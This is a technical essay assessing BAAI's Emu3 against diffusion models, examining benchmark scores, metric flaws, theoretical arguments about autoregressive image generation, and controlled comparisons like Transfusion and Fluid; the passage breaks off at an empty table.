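Emu3 does considerably worse on FID than the best diffusion models in BAAI's table. It scores 12.8, compared with 6.78 for Transfusion, 7.32 for PixArt-alpha and 9.93 for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. After preference optimisation, Emu3's score worsened to 19.3, even though BAAI's human raters preferred the optimised model's images for both visual quality and match to the prompt.

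The way FID works can explain how both could happen. An image-recognition network turns every real and generated image into a list of features, and FID compares the two collections through their averages and their spread. If there were only one feature, the formula would be

FID = (mean of real − mean of generated)² + (spread of real − spread of generated)²

where spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a spread of 2. A generator whose images are all slightly off, with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, gets an FID of 1. A generator whose images are all typical but too alike, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5, gets 2.25. The second generator might well produce the better individual pictures. FID never compares an image with its prompt, or with anything else on its own.

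The real images in this test come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) shows that COCO is a poor choice for judging image quality. Lee and Pak generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using between 15 and 50 denoising steps, and compared them with six sets of real images. More steps generally gave better images, according to a model that predicts human preference. FID improved as expected when the real images were all faces, but it got worse on COCO. With a reference set as varied as COCO, FID was more closely related to how much of that variety the generator covered than to the quality of each image. The study used only one generator, but *SDXL* (2023) reports a similar result. People clearly preferred SDXL to the two earlier Stable Diffusion models tested, yet it had the worst COCO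 FID of the three.

Preference optimisation may therefore well have made Emu3's images both more attractive and less varied. BAAI's own explanation is that its preference data emphasised overall beauty, which the automatic measures don't capture well. BAAI reports no separate measure of variety, so its results cannot confirm either explanation.

This may also explain part of the gap between Emu3's FID of 12.8 and Transfusion's 6.78. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) argues that COCO FID favours models whose training data look like COCO, and BAAI selected attractive images and included some made by other generators. But *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023), which collected 207,000 responses from over 1,000 people about images from 41 models, found that diffusion models made the most realistic images and that FID ranked them too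 low. If that bias also applies here, it favours Emu3 over Transfusion, which uses diffusion. FID is therefore weak evidence of whether Emu3's pictures look better or worse than Transfusion's.

### The human study

Given these problems, BAAI collected 100 prompts and had three people judge the images generated from each one for visual quality and match to the prompt. It combined the two into a weighted score. Emu3 scored higher than SDXL and about the same as the commercial systems DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v5.2.

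The study measures what users care about more directly than any automatic score, but it's small. If the judges had simply chosen between two systems, 100 independent votes would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 300 would give about 6. The margin for BAAI's 300 votes would fall between those, because three people judged each prompt and votes on the same prompt aren't independent. SDXL's developers collected 17,153 votes comparing it with Midjourney v5.1, and 54.9% favored SDXL. A study of BAAI's size could not have distinguished that result from a tie. "On par with DALL-E 3" therefore means that BAAI found no large difference, but it could have missed a modest one in either direction.

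### Video

BAAI evaluated Emu3's video generation on VBench. *VBench* (2023) introduced this benchmark as an alternative to single-number ratings of video models. It scores 16 aspects of a video separately, such as smoothness of motion and consistency of the background, and its developers collected human preferences to check each one. BAAI reports 11 of these scores and a total that combines all 16. Emu3's total of 80.96 ranks fifth among 14 models, above OpenSora 1.2 at 79.76 and below Gen-3, a commercial model, at 82.32. The other 13 are all diffusion models.

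The separate scores are more informative than the total. They show that Emu3's videos have a lot of movement, but the movement is less often what the user asked for. Emu3 has the highest score for dynamic degree, which measures how much motion a video contains, at 79.27. The next highest is 70.97, and OpenSora has 42.39. But Emu3 has the lowest score for human action, which tests whether people in the video do what the prompt says. It scored 77.71, and every other model scored at least 86. Emu3 ranks second for placing objects in the right spatial relationship and second from the bottom for showing the right scene.

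According to *WorldJen* (2026), which presents another video benchmark, VBench gives dynamic degree, its measure of movement, half the weight of the other quality measures. Even so, Emu3's 37-point lead over OpenSora on this measure could account for its entire 1.2-point lead in the total score. *WorldJen* also found that VBench can understate real differences between models. Across six models, a VBench score for human anatomy varied by only 0.077 of the scale, while WorldJen's measure of how well videos depict people varied by 0.304. WorldJen's developers have an interest in finding such faults, but their result is a reason not to make much of a one-point gap.

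Emu3's video scores also depend on the two extra models that stabilised and enlarged its clips before testing. Stabilisation could plausibly raise its smoothness and consistency scores, and BAAI published no scores for the unprocessed clips.

### Image understanding

BAAI post-trained a version of Emu3 for understanding and tested it on 15 benchmarks. This version did better than the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 on seven and worse on eight.

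| Benchmark | What it mostly tests | Emu3 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | Reading text in images | 687 | 532 |
| ChartQA | Questions about charts | 68.6 | 54.8 |
| SEED-Bench | General image questions | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| MMMU | College-level questions | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| VQAv2 | Questions about everyday photographs | 75.1 | 81.8 |
| MMBench | A broad range of visual skills | 58.5 | 67.4 |

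Emu3 is strongest on text, charts, documents and diagrams, and mostly weaker on photographs and general knowledge. This may be because BAAI added millions of charts, tables and text-heavy images to the training data. Emu3's largest percentage-point lead over LLaVA-1.6 is 89.2 to 70.2 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The training data make this lead harder to interpret, because BAAI notes that Emu3 had seen images from the related training set and makes no such note for LLaVA-1.6.

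BAAI's claim that Emu3 beats LLaVA-1.6 comes from averaging 12 of the 15 benchmarks. With OCRBench converted to a 100-point scale, the published scores average 62.1 for Emu3 and 61.7 for LLaVA-1.6. LLaVA-1.6 wins eight of the 12, but Emu3 wins by larger margins. Without OCRBench, LLaVA-1.6 would lead by 62.5 to 61.5, and it would also lead if ChartQA were left out instead. The two models are about equally good overall, with different strengths.

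Both Emu3 and LLaVA-1.6 generate their answers by next-token prediction. They differ in how they take in images, since LLaVA-1.6 uses CLIP's continuous features and Emu3 uses codebook tokens. LLaVA-1.6 also, unlike Emu3, starts from a pretrained language model. The results therefore bear on whether a unified model needs CLIP, but they are not evidence against diffusion, because none of the models in the table uses diffusion to answer questions.

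### Why the tables cannot rank the two methods

BAAI compared finished systems, which differ in much more than their method, including training data and model size. Any of these other differences could be large enough to produce the gaps in the tables. BAAI also took most of the other systems' image scores from earlier papers.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports GenEval scores for several versions of the model that all use the same diffusion method. In a small model, replacing half of the original captions with synthetic ones raised the score from 0.433 to 0.498. In the main series, enlarging the network raised it from 0.58 to 0.68, preference optimisation raised it to 0.71, and increasing the resolution from 512×512 to 1,024×1,024 pixels raised it to 0.74. The main series therefore gained 0.16 without changing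 how the model generates images, which is more than Emu3's headline lead of 0.11 over SDXL.

Scores within each method vary just as widely across developers. In BAAI's GenEval table, diffusion models range from 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.74 for Stable Diffusion 3. On original prompts, autoregressive models range from 0.32 for LlamaGen to 0.54 for Emu3. On VBench, the worst and best diffusion models are 6.6 points apart, and Emu3 is within 1.4 points of the best. Whether a system uses autoregression or diffusion therefore does not reliably predict its score.

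SDXL is also a weak stand-in for diffusion as a whole. It was over a year old when BAAI released Emu3, and the paper on Stable Diffusion 3 had been out for six months. The largest Stable Diffusion 3 model has 8 billion parameters, the same as Emu3. At 512×512 pixels, with original prompts and no preference optimisation, it scored 0.68 on GenEval, while Emu3 scored 0.54 under the same conditions. This is a better comparison than the one with SDXL, but neither result can show whether autoregression or diffusion is better, because the systems differ in other ways too. Stable Diffusion 3 had different training data from Emu3 and used three pretrained text encoders, the largest of which adds 4.7 billion parameters.

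The tables support the claim that Emu3 was competitive with several well-known models from 2023 and 2024, including specialised ones. They also show that autoregression had more potential than Chameleon's recent results suggested. Chameleon scored 0.39 on GenEval, and its 34-billion-parameter version scored 69.6 on VQAv2, compared with 75.1 for Emu3, which is about a quarter of the size. But the tables do not show that autoregression is better than diffusion.

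BAAI's best reply is that Emu3 doesn't need to outscore specialised systems, because matching them with one simple network and fewer pretrained components is itself the finding. SDXL relies on CLIP to process its prompts, and LLaVA-1.6 starts with both CLIP and a pretrained language model. Emu3 uses neither and still roughly matches both systems, with a design that also generates video.

This is a good reply, and Emu3 shouldn't be judged only by whether it came first. But there are two problems with using it to argue for autoregression. First, Emu3 had some help from pretrained models, since GPT-4V and Emu2 wrote its captions and GPT-4V rewrote the prompts behind its best GenEval score. Second, BAAI's table lists no pretrained text model for Transfusion either, and Transfusion makes its images by diffusion. It scored 0.63 on the original GenEval prompts, compared with Emu3's 0.54. The finding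 that a unified model can do without pretrained parts is important, but it also holds for at least one model that uses diffusion. Emu3's advantage is that it extends the approach to video, for which BAAI lists no Transfusion result.

### How far scores had moved by 2026

Emu3's image scores were respectable in 2024 but are now far behind. In August 2025, *Echo-4o* reported that current models usually scored 0.8 to 0.9 on GenEval. In the study by Kamath and colleagues that December, human judges accepted 96.7% of the images that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made from rewritten GenEval prompts. Emu3 has also fallen behind on understanding. BAGEL, a 2025 model that generates images by diffusion, scores above 50 on MMMU, compared with Emu3's 31.6.

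At this level, the images that GenEval still marks wrong are often correct. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images follow complex prompts, had GPT-5.5 check 227 of its images that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 (84%) of them correct.

Researchers have responded with harder tests. GenEval 2, by Kamath and colleagues, combines up to ten requirements in one prompt, such as "seven purple flamingos" beside several other objects, and counts an image as correct only if it meets all of them. The best of the eight models tested did so for 35.8% of the prompts. *GenOlympiad* (2026) uses the hardest prompts its developers could collect, and reports 23.9% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 14.9% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. These tests still leave room for one system to score clearly higher than another, but on GenEval a new autoregressive model and a new diffusion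 model could both score above 0.9 and still differ a great deal in quality.

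## Theoretical arguments for and against generating images token by token

Since the benchmark tables cannot rank the two methods, BAAI's stronger claims also need an argument from how the methods work.

Expressive power doesn't favor either autoregression or diffusion. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that the product of next-token predictions can represent any distribution over sequences. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) states that diffusion can express any continuous distribution, given unlimited resources and accurate enough estimates. Real networks have limited size, data and computing time, so the dispute is about which method makes smaller errors with the same resources.

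### What the codebook loses

For Emu3, "any distribution over sequences" means sequences of codes, and no sequence of codes may reproduce a given photograph exactly. BAAI measured the loss by running 3,172 videos through the tokenizer and back. At 512×512 pixels, *Emu3* reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 22.69 decibels. PSNR is a rescaled average of the squared pixel error:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

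Solving for the mean squared error gives 65,025 / 10^2.269 = 350, and its square root is 18.7, so the typical pixel is off by about 19 of 255 grey levels. The visible error is smaller than this suggests, because PSNR also penalises harmless changes, such as blades of grass that have moved by a pixel. Still images may also be reconstructed more accurately than these videos, in which four frames share one set of 4,096 tokens.

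The loss becomes obvious in small text. If a letter is about as large as one 8×8 block, a single code has to convey which letter it is, its position in the block and the colours of the ink and paper. With 62 letters and digits, 64 positions and ten colour combinations, that makes 39,680 patterns. Emu3 has only 32,768 codes, and they also have to cover leaves, skin and everything else. Neighbouring codes can carry some of this information, but not much when they have their own letters to encode. A letter 64 pixels high and wide is easier to encode because it covers 64 blocks, and each code only has to describe a piece of an edge. Small faces have the same problem as small text, and people notice even slight changes to a face.

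*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 6,000 images containing text. It kept only words that a text-recognition program could read in the originals, passed the images through various tokenizers, and counted how many words the program still read perfectly. It did not test Emu3's tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Representation | Pixels per side of a block | Words read at 256×256 | Words read at 1,024×1,024 |
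|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (image only resized) | – | – | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Chameleon | Discrete | 16 | 2.9% | 23.5% |
| LlamaGen | Discrete | 16 | 4.3% | 27.2% |
| LlamaGen, finer grid | Discrete | 8 | 29.4% | 63.9% |
| Open-MAGVIT2, finer grid | Discrete | 8 | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| UniTok | Discrete, several codebooks | 16 | 44.6% | 49.7% |
| SDXL | Continuous | 8 | 34.2% | 67.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Continuous | 8 | 67.0% | 89.7% |
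| FLUX.1-dev | Continuous | 8 | 75.9% | 93.1% |

The best continuous tokenizers do far better than the discrete ones, but SDXL's does slightly worse than the best discrete one at both resolutions. PSNR doesn't reflect some of these differences. At 256×256, UniTok preserves more readable words than SDXL's tokenizer, although its PSNR is lower (21.15 compared with 22.52).

The cleanest comparison uses Nvidia's Cosmos video tokenizers, which come in discrete and continuous versions with the same architecture. Like Emu3's tokenizer, both compress each block of 8×8 pixels across four frames into one position. When the shorter side of the video was 256 pixels, a text-recognition program read 30.1% of words after discrete coding and 45.4% after continuous coding. For small text, the figures were 1.5% and 5.8%.

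A continuous tokenizer usually stores much more data than a discrete one, so even this pair doesn't show that rounding itself is harmful. *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation* (2025) found that the total count of numbers in the code predicts reconstruction quality better than the code's shape or the computation spent on it. One of its set-ups stores 16 numbers for each 8×8 block of pixels. For a 512×512 image, that is 65,536 numbers, or 131 kilobytes at two bytes each, compared with 7.7 kilobytes for Emu3's tokens. A discrete tokenizer could close some of the gap in quality by storing more.

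Enlarging the codebook reduces quantization error, because the nearest entry is closer to the encoder's vector. But each doubling adds only one bit per token, so going from Emu3's 32,768 codes to 262,144 raises the information per token from 15 bits to 18. *Scalable Image Tokenization with Index Backpropagation Quantization* (2024) trained a tokenizer with 262,144 codes, 84% of them in use, and found that larger codebooks improved both reconstruction and generation.

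But a larger codebook also makes the next token harder to predict. In *When Worse is Better*, Ramanujan, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) compared codebooks of about 1,000, 16,000 and 131,000 codes. The largest always reconstructed images best, but with little training compute, the smallest generated better images than the largest, by 5 to 10 points of FID. This order reversed only with more compute. The middle codebook was best or tied for best at generation at every compute level. Their generators had at most about 775 million parameters, so a model of Emu3's size could probably use more codes.

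Cross-entropy, the training loss, has a related weakness. It depends only on the probability of the correct code, so it penalizes a nearly identical shade of blue as much as a brick texture. The squared error in flow matching is smaller for near misses. *REAR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's wrong tokens with other wrong tokens that were closer to the correct ones. The decoded images came out closer to the originals, even though the number of errors stayed the same.

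### Whether errors compound

The best-known argument against autoregression comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who made it about language models. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

An Emu3 image has 4,096 tokens. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of spoiling the output, only 1.7% of images would come out right, and a five-second clip of 122,880 tokens would almost never come out right. For half of all images to come out right, the chance per token would have to be about 1 in 5,900.

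LeCun's formula for how errors compound carries the condition "assuming independence of errors", which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes from his slide. The formula also assumes that no error can be repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct, but that we need to test whether trained systems meet the assumptions. Image generation often doesn't meet them. A slightly wrong code in a patch of sky rarely ruins the picture, because later tokens can fit in with it and produce a slightly different sky.

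Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose a formula with two error rates. A few key tokens, k of them, have a high error rate, and the rest have a low one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Having two error rates makes no difference at a fixed length. It helps as images get larger because the number of key tokens, k, may grow more slowly than the total, n. Suppose an image of 4,096 tokens has 40 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have a rate of 0.001%. The image comes out right 64% of the time. Doubling its width and height makes 16,384 tokens. If the layout still depends on 40 decisions, the success rate drops only to 57%, but if the number of key tokens also quadruples, it drops to 17%. Arbuzov and colleagues drew their evidence from studies of language models and did not fit the formula to data, so applying their argument to images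 remains a plausible guess.

Dependence between errors can also reduce accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on repetitive tasks with one right answer at each step. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed faster than LeCun's formula predicts, because earlier steps raised the error rate of later ones.

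Learning theory offers a more precise answer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied models that learn by imitating examples, which includes next-token prediction. Suppose one of the candidate models matches the true distribution exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, training on m example sequences with the usual logarithmic loss gives

D² ≤ 2 · ln(number of candidate models / δ) / m

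where D measures the distance between the distribution of generated sequences and the true one. The length of the sequence doesn't appear in the formula, so longer outputs need not be worse. The guarantee fails if no candidate matches exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that D² can then grow in proportion to length even when one of the candidates is close to the truth, and that no training objective built from per-token losses avoids this in the worst case. No network matches the distribution of all images exactly, so an image generator could run into this problem. How badly it does is a matter for experiment.

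During training, an autoregressive model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, but during generation it has to rely on its own earlier predictions. This mismatch is called exposure bias. In an experiment, He and colleagues gave a model the same number of true tokens from a real image, either all at the start or scattered through the sequence. When the true tokens were scattered, the model's mistakes entered the context earlier, and the resulting images were less like the original. The researchers argue that exposure bias is worse for images than for text, because a sequence that the tokenizer's decoder never encountered in training can spread visible faults across the picture.

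Their remedy was to train the model on contexts containing random wrong tokens and to have it also predict the codes' vectors. This improved FID from 3.02 to 1.86 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without changing the tokenizer or the order of generation. The size of the gain suggests that much of the damage is avoidable, though how much depends on the tokenizer. With one designed for autoregression, FID was already 1.50 and improved only to 1.42.

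Diffusion has exposure bias too. A flow-matching model trains on exact mixtures of image and noise, but during generation each input comes from its own previous step. Huang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ReflexFlow*, prove that the expected final error is no larger than the sum of two parts:

final error ≤ ∫ (velocity error on exact mixtures) dt + ∫ (change in velocity caused by the model's own drift) dt

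Ordinary training reduces only the first part. When Huang and colleagues added a loss that steers drifting samples back towards the image, FID on a set of small face pictures fell by 36%. *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) had already found that errors accumulate over the steps of older diffusion models. Diffusion still takes far fewer steps, and each step can revise the whole image, whereas Emu3 can never change a token it has generated. Compounding errors are therefore a bigger risk for Emu3, but diffusion models face them too.

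### Row by row or coarse to fine

Emu3 generates image patches in raster order, row by row from the top left. In a landscape, it therefore fixes the details of the sky before it generates any of the ground. The chain rule of probability is exact for any order, but some orders may be easier for a network of limited size to learn.

Next-scale prediction, which a model called VAR introduced in 2024, replaces the next patch with the next resolution. The model first generates a tiny version of the image, then a larger one based on it, and so on. If r₁ to r_K are the grids of tokens from coarsest to finest, then

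p(image) = p(r₁) · p(r₂ | r₁) · … · p(r_K | r₁, …, r_K₋₁)

The model generates all the tokens of one grid in a single call. With grids of 1×1, 2×2, 4×4 and so on up to 64×64, an image takes 5,461 tokens but only seven calls. In raster order, the 64×64 grid alone takes 4,096 calls. *VPG* (2026), which covers recent autoregressive image and video models, also lists Infinity, which codes each token as a string of bits to avoid choosing from one enormous list. NextFlow, a later unified model, uses next-scale prediction to generate images.

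Drawing all the tokens in a grid at once is faster, but the choice of one token then can't depend on the choice of another. Suppose two neighbouring patches should be either both red or both blue, with equal probability. If the coarser grids haven't determined the colour, drawing the patches independently gives a mismatch half the time. Raster order avoids this because the model uses the first patch's colour to predict the second.

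Raster order may not be much of a handicap, despite the appeal of coarse-to-fine order. A raster model trained with He and colleagues' remedy beat VAR at the same size and training budget. It also beat SiT, a flow-matching model. Ramanujan and colleagues found raster order the best of those they tried, and improved it further by training the tokenizer's encoder to produce tokens that are easy to predict from earlier ones. Reconstruction got slightly worse, but generation improved, reaching the same quality with roughly half the training compute.

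### Why 4,096 calls cost less than they seem to

Emu3 makes far more model calls per image than a diffusion model, but each call processes only one new token. A 512×512 image takes Emu3 4,096 calls, or twice that with guidance, while a diffusion model may need 25. Emu3 stores its results for earlier tokens and reuses them. Without that cache, it would process every earlier token again at each call, for about 8.4 million token computations instead of 4,096.

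Generating an image token by token can take fewer arithmetic operations than diffusion. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter autoregressive model needs about 66 trillion operations to generate 4,096 tokens. A diffusion transformer of the same size, processing 4,096 positions in each of 25 steps, needs 25 times as many, or about 1,640 trillion.

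Generating a single image token by token is slower than diffusion because it reads far more data from memory. Each call to the network reads all its parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Autoregression makes 4,096 calls and reads 66 terabytes in total, while diffusion makes 25 calls and reads 0.4 terabytes. On an idealised processor that reads 3 terabytes and performs 500 trillion operations per second, the autoregressive image takes about 22 seconds, nearly all of it spent reading memory, and the diffusion image takes about 3 seconds, nearly all of it spent on arithmetic.

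Autoregression takes less processor time per image when it serves many users at once, because each reading of the parameters serves every image in the batch. A batch of 32 images takes about 34 seconds, including the time spent on the caches, or roughly one second per image. Diffusion gains little from batching because it already keeps the processor busy. Autoregression can therefore be cheap for the operator, but each user still waits about 34 seconds.

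Developers can also reduce the computation that diffusion needs. Many diffusion transformers merge each 2×2 group of positions into one, which cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter. Distillation trains a model to take fewer steps, and some methods aim for a single step, according to *The paradox of diffusion distillation* (2024). In autoregression, each call takes longer as the sequence grows because it has to read a larger cache. Generating Emu3's five-second clip on the same idealised processor would take about 16 minutes.

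### Simplicity and reinforcement learning

BAAI's main argument for generating images token by token is simplicity, since developers can use the tools they already have for language models. Dieleman (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* that mastering two methods at once is a burden, and doubts that practitioners will accept it in the long run. But Dieleman thinks they could avoid it by using either autoregression or diffusion for everything, and doesn't predict which will win.

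A more specific advantage is that the token probabilities BAAI used for preference optimisation also suit reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs, receives a reward for each, and makes the better ones more likely. In its basic form, the update to the parameters is proportional to

(reward − average reward) · ∑ ∇ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where ∇ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the log-probability fastest. The update has the same form for text and images, so methods developed for language models carry over almost unchanged.

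A flow-matching model is less convenient. Once it has drawn the initial noise, its path to the image is fixed, so the individual steps have no probabilities to raise or lower. The finished image does have a probability, but calculating it means tracking how the velocity field stretches and squeezes space along the whole path. Developers usually add a little fresh noise at each step instead, and adjust the velocity so that the overall distribution stays the same. If μ is where the step would land without the fresh noise, and s is the noise's standard deviation, then

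log p(z_(t+Δt) | z_t) = −‖z_(t+Δt) − μ‖² / (2s²) + constant

The same update rule now works, applied to 25 steps instead of 4,096 tokens. Reinforcement learning on flow models therefore requires an extra construction and more tuning, but it is possible in principle.

Emu3's probabilities are also less exact in practice than the formula implies. In its image tests, BAAI used guidance and discarded unlikely tokens, so it sampled from a different distribution than the one the network was trained to predict. Reinforcement learning has to correct for this difference or sample without guidance and without discarding tokens.

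### Where the two methods overlap

Several of these arguments apply only to Emu3's kind of autoregression. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization*, showed that an autoregressive model doesn't need a codebook. It needs a way to score predictions of the next token and a way to draw one, and diffusion can supply both for continuous tokens. In their design, the transformer processes the known tokens and outputs a vector c for the next position. A much smaller network then removes noise from that one token, with c as its guide. The loss is

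L = average of ‖ noise − predicted noise(x_t, t, c) ‖²

where x_t is the true token x mixed with noise. The two networks train together. During generation, the small network takes 100 steps per token by default, but the large one doesn't have to repeat its work at each of them.

Li and colleagues also gave up the fixed order. Their masked autoregressive model fills in random sets of tokens, several at a time, and every known token can influence every other. It can't use the cache that reduces the computation in each of Emu3's calls, but it needs far fewer calls. It generated 256×256 images in under 0.3 seconds each with an FID below 2.0, and the best version had an FID close to 1.55.

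This answers the objection about codebooks but weakens BAAI's case. The model uses a diffusion loss, so images and text no longer share one loss, and the model no longer provides simple token probabilities. Tokens drawn in the same set can also clash, like the red and blue patches. Li and colleagues call their procedure "next set-of-tokens prediction" and count it as autoregression, but by that standard much of discrete diffusion would count too.

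Dieleman describes diffusion as approximate autoregression over spatial frequencies, which makes the two methods less distinct. Low frequencies are the broad shapes and colours of an image, and high frequencies are its fine detail. In natural images, the power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², while random noise has the same power at every frequency. Increasing noise therefore drowns out the fine detail first.

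With the flow-matching mixture (1 − t) · noise + t · data, a frequency stands out from the noise when its power in the clean image, relative to the noise, exceeds ((1 − t)/t)². If that power is 10,000/f², the highest frequency that stands out is 100 · t/(1 − t), which is about 2 at t = 0.02, 11 at t = 0.1 and 100 at t = 0.5. As generation proceeds, the model adds finer detail to the coarse structure, much as next-scale prediction does. *DCTdiff* (2024) suggests that the decline in an image's power at higher frequencies also explains VAR's success. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern in the compressed representations that modern diffusion models use, and its method saves computation by starting at low resolution.

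Dieleman thinks this helps explain why diffusion works so well for images. Developers can weight each noise level in the loss, and therefore each scale of detail, to emphasise what people notice. Emu3's loss gives every visual token the same weight. The explanation has no obvious counterpart in text, so it gives no reason to expect diffusion to work as well there.

Dieleman notes that the coarse-to-fine order is gradual, holds only on average over many images, and fails for raw audio, whose power doesn't fall steadily with frequency. Falck and colleagues tested whether diffusion needs this order. They shaped the noise to match the power of the images at each frequency, so that every frequency faded at the same rate and the model had to generate all of them together. With 1,000 steps and the better of two noise schedules for each method, this version scored 13.6 on FID against 13.9 for standard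 diffusion on tiny pictures of objects and animals, and 19.8 against 20.1 on churches. On faces it did worse, at 8.6 against 6.6. The images were at most 128×128 pixels, so large models might behave differently. But if diffusion can work about as well without the coarse-to-fine order on two of three datasets, its success doesn't depend on its resemblance to autoregression.

Dieleman notes that autoregression can also count as a special case of discrete diffusion, in which the corruption masks tokens one by one from right to left. Describing autoregression as diffusion, or diffusion as autoregression, gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

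## Controlled experiments on images and on text

Theory leaves open whether autoregression or diffusion gets more out of the same data and computing time, so several research groups have trained models side by side to compare them. Ideally, such an experiment would change only the method, but this is hard because a new loss usually needs a new image representation and often a different order of generation.

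### A hybrid against Chameleon's recipe

*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing Emu3's method directly. It compares its own hybrid of autoregression and diffusion with the approach of Meta's Chameleon, which predicts codebook tokens as Emu3 does.

Transfusion trains one transformer on the sum of two losses, next-token prediction for text and diffusion for the continuous vectors that represent images:

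L = L_text + λ · L_image, with L_image = average of ‖ noise − predicted noise ‖² and λ = 5

During generation, the model writes text token by token until it produces a marker that opens an image. The program then appends a block of pure noise, removes the noise over 250 steps, adds a closing marker and goes back to text.

Transfusion also differs from a language model in its attention mask, which controls which positions can use information from which others. In a language model, each token can use only the tokens before it. Transfusion keeps this rule for text but lets every patch of an image use every other patch of the same image. If a caption comes before the image and a comment after it, the patches can use the caption and each other, but not the comment. In a model with 0.76 billion parameters, this change improved FID from 61.3 to 20.3. It made almost no difference (16.8 to 16.7) once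 Zhou and colleagues had added small convolutional networks before and after the transformer, which already pass information between patches in both directions.

The Transfusion paper compared its design with Chameleon's by training both at five sizes, from 0.16 to 7 billion parameters, on up to 0.5 trillion tokens, half text and half images. The two image tokenizers had the same architecture, data and training compute, and differed only in the codebook and its loss. The last column of the table gives the compute Transfusion needed to match the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon model, estimated from trend lines across the sizes.

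| Test | Transfusion, 7B | Chameleon's recipe, 7B | Compute needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID on COCO (lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 2.9% |
| CLIP score (match between image and prompt) | 25.5 | 24.3 | 31.9% |
| CIDEr (quality of written captions) | 27.2 | 18.0 | 21.8% |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 48.9% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 4.28 | 4.69 | 52.6% |
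| Accuracy on Llama 2's text tests | 61.5% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

The hybrid won every test. The size of its advantage on images is much less certain, since it needs 34 times less compute when measured by FID but about three times less when measured by CLIP score. FID has weaknesses on COCO, so the figure of 34 is weak evidence of how efficient diffusion is in general.

The comparison was also imperfectly matched because it equalised tokens rather than images. Transfusion merges each 2×2 group of vectors into one position, so a 256×256 image takes 256 positions. The shared tokenizer design implies that the Chameleon models use one token per vector, or 1,024 per image. With the same token budget, Transfusion would therefore have trained on about four times as many images. The classifier-free guidance setting, however, put Transfusion at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues used Chameleon's guidance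 strength for both designs and found that it was not the best one for Transfusion.

The Chameleon models are a reasonable stand-in for Emu3. Their codebook has 16,384 entries, or 14 bits per token, which comes to 0.22 bits per pixel, close to the 0.23 of Emu3's tokenizer. No later matched test of pure next-token prediction against a hybrid appears to come closer to Emu3's 8 billion parameters. But the experiments used small images and no video, and BAAI's later results suggest that next-token prediction can do better than it did with Chameleon's recipe.

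### Codebook, order or loss

Transfusion dropped the codebook, the fixed order and the next-token loss for images together, so its win doesn't show which change mattered. *Fluid* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the first two separately. It compared four kinds of autoregressive image model, combining discrete or continuous tokens with raster or random order, at sizes from about 150 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model represented a 256×256 image as 256 tokens. The continuous ones used a small diffusion network to sample each token, as in masked autoregressive models without a codebook.

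The loss on held-out images fell steadily with model size for all four combinations of token type (discrete or continuous) and generation order (raster or random), but lower loss did not always mean better images. Models that, like Emu3, generate discrete tokens in raster order stopped improving on FID and GenEval at around 1 billion parameters, while models with continuous tokens in random order kept improving up to 3 billion. Continuous tokens mainly improved visual quality, and random order mainly helped with counting and position, which depend on the layout of the whole picture.

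This is evidence against Emu3's design, but it is weaker than it first appears. Fan and colleagues' discrete tokenizer stored each image as 256 tokens of 13 bits, or 0.05 bits per pixel, less than a quarter of what Emu3's stores, so an unusually lossy codebook may explain some of the plateau. The experiment also can't separate the effect of generation order from that of the attention mask, because the random-order models let all known tokens attend to one another, while the raster models let each token attend only to earlier ones. Ramanujan and colleagues had found raster order the best in their own test of generation orders.

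The largest Fluid model, with 10.5 billion parameters, scored 0.69 on GenEval, slightly below the 0.70 of the 3.1-billion-parameter version. Even the best variant stopped scoring higher on GenEval, though its FID still improved.

A more recent comparison adds a third option, using diffusion for text as well. In *Multimodal Flow*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three designs with the same data, training schedule and number of trainable parameters.

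| Design | GenEval | VQAv2 | MMBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
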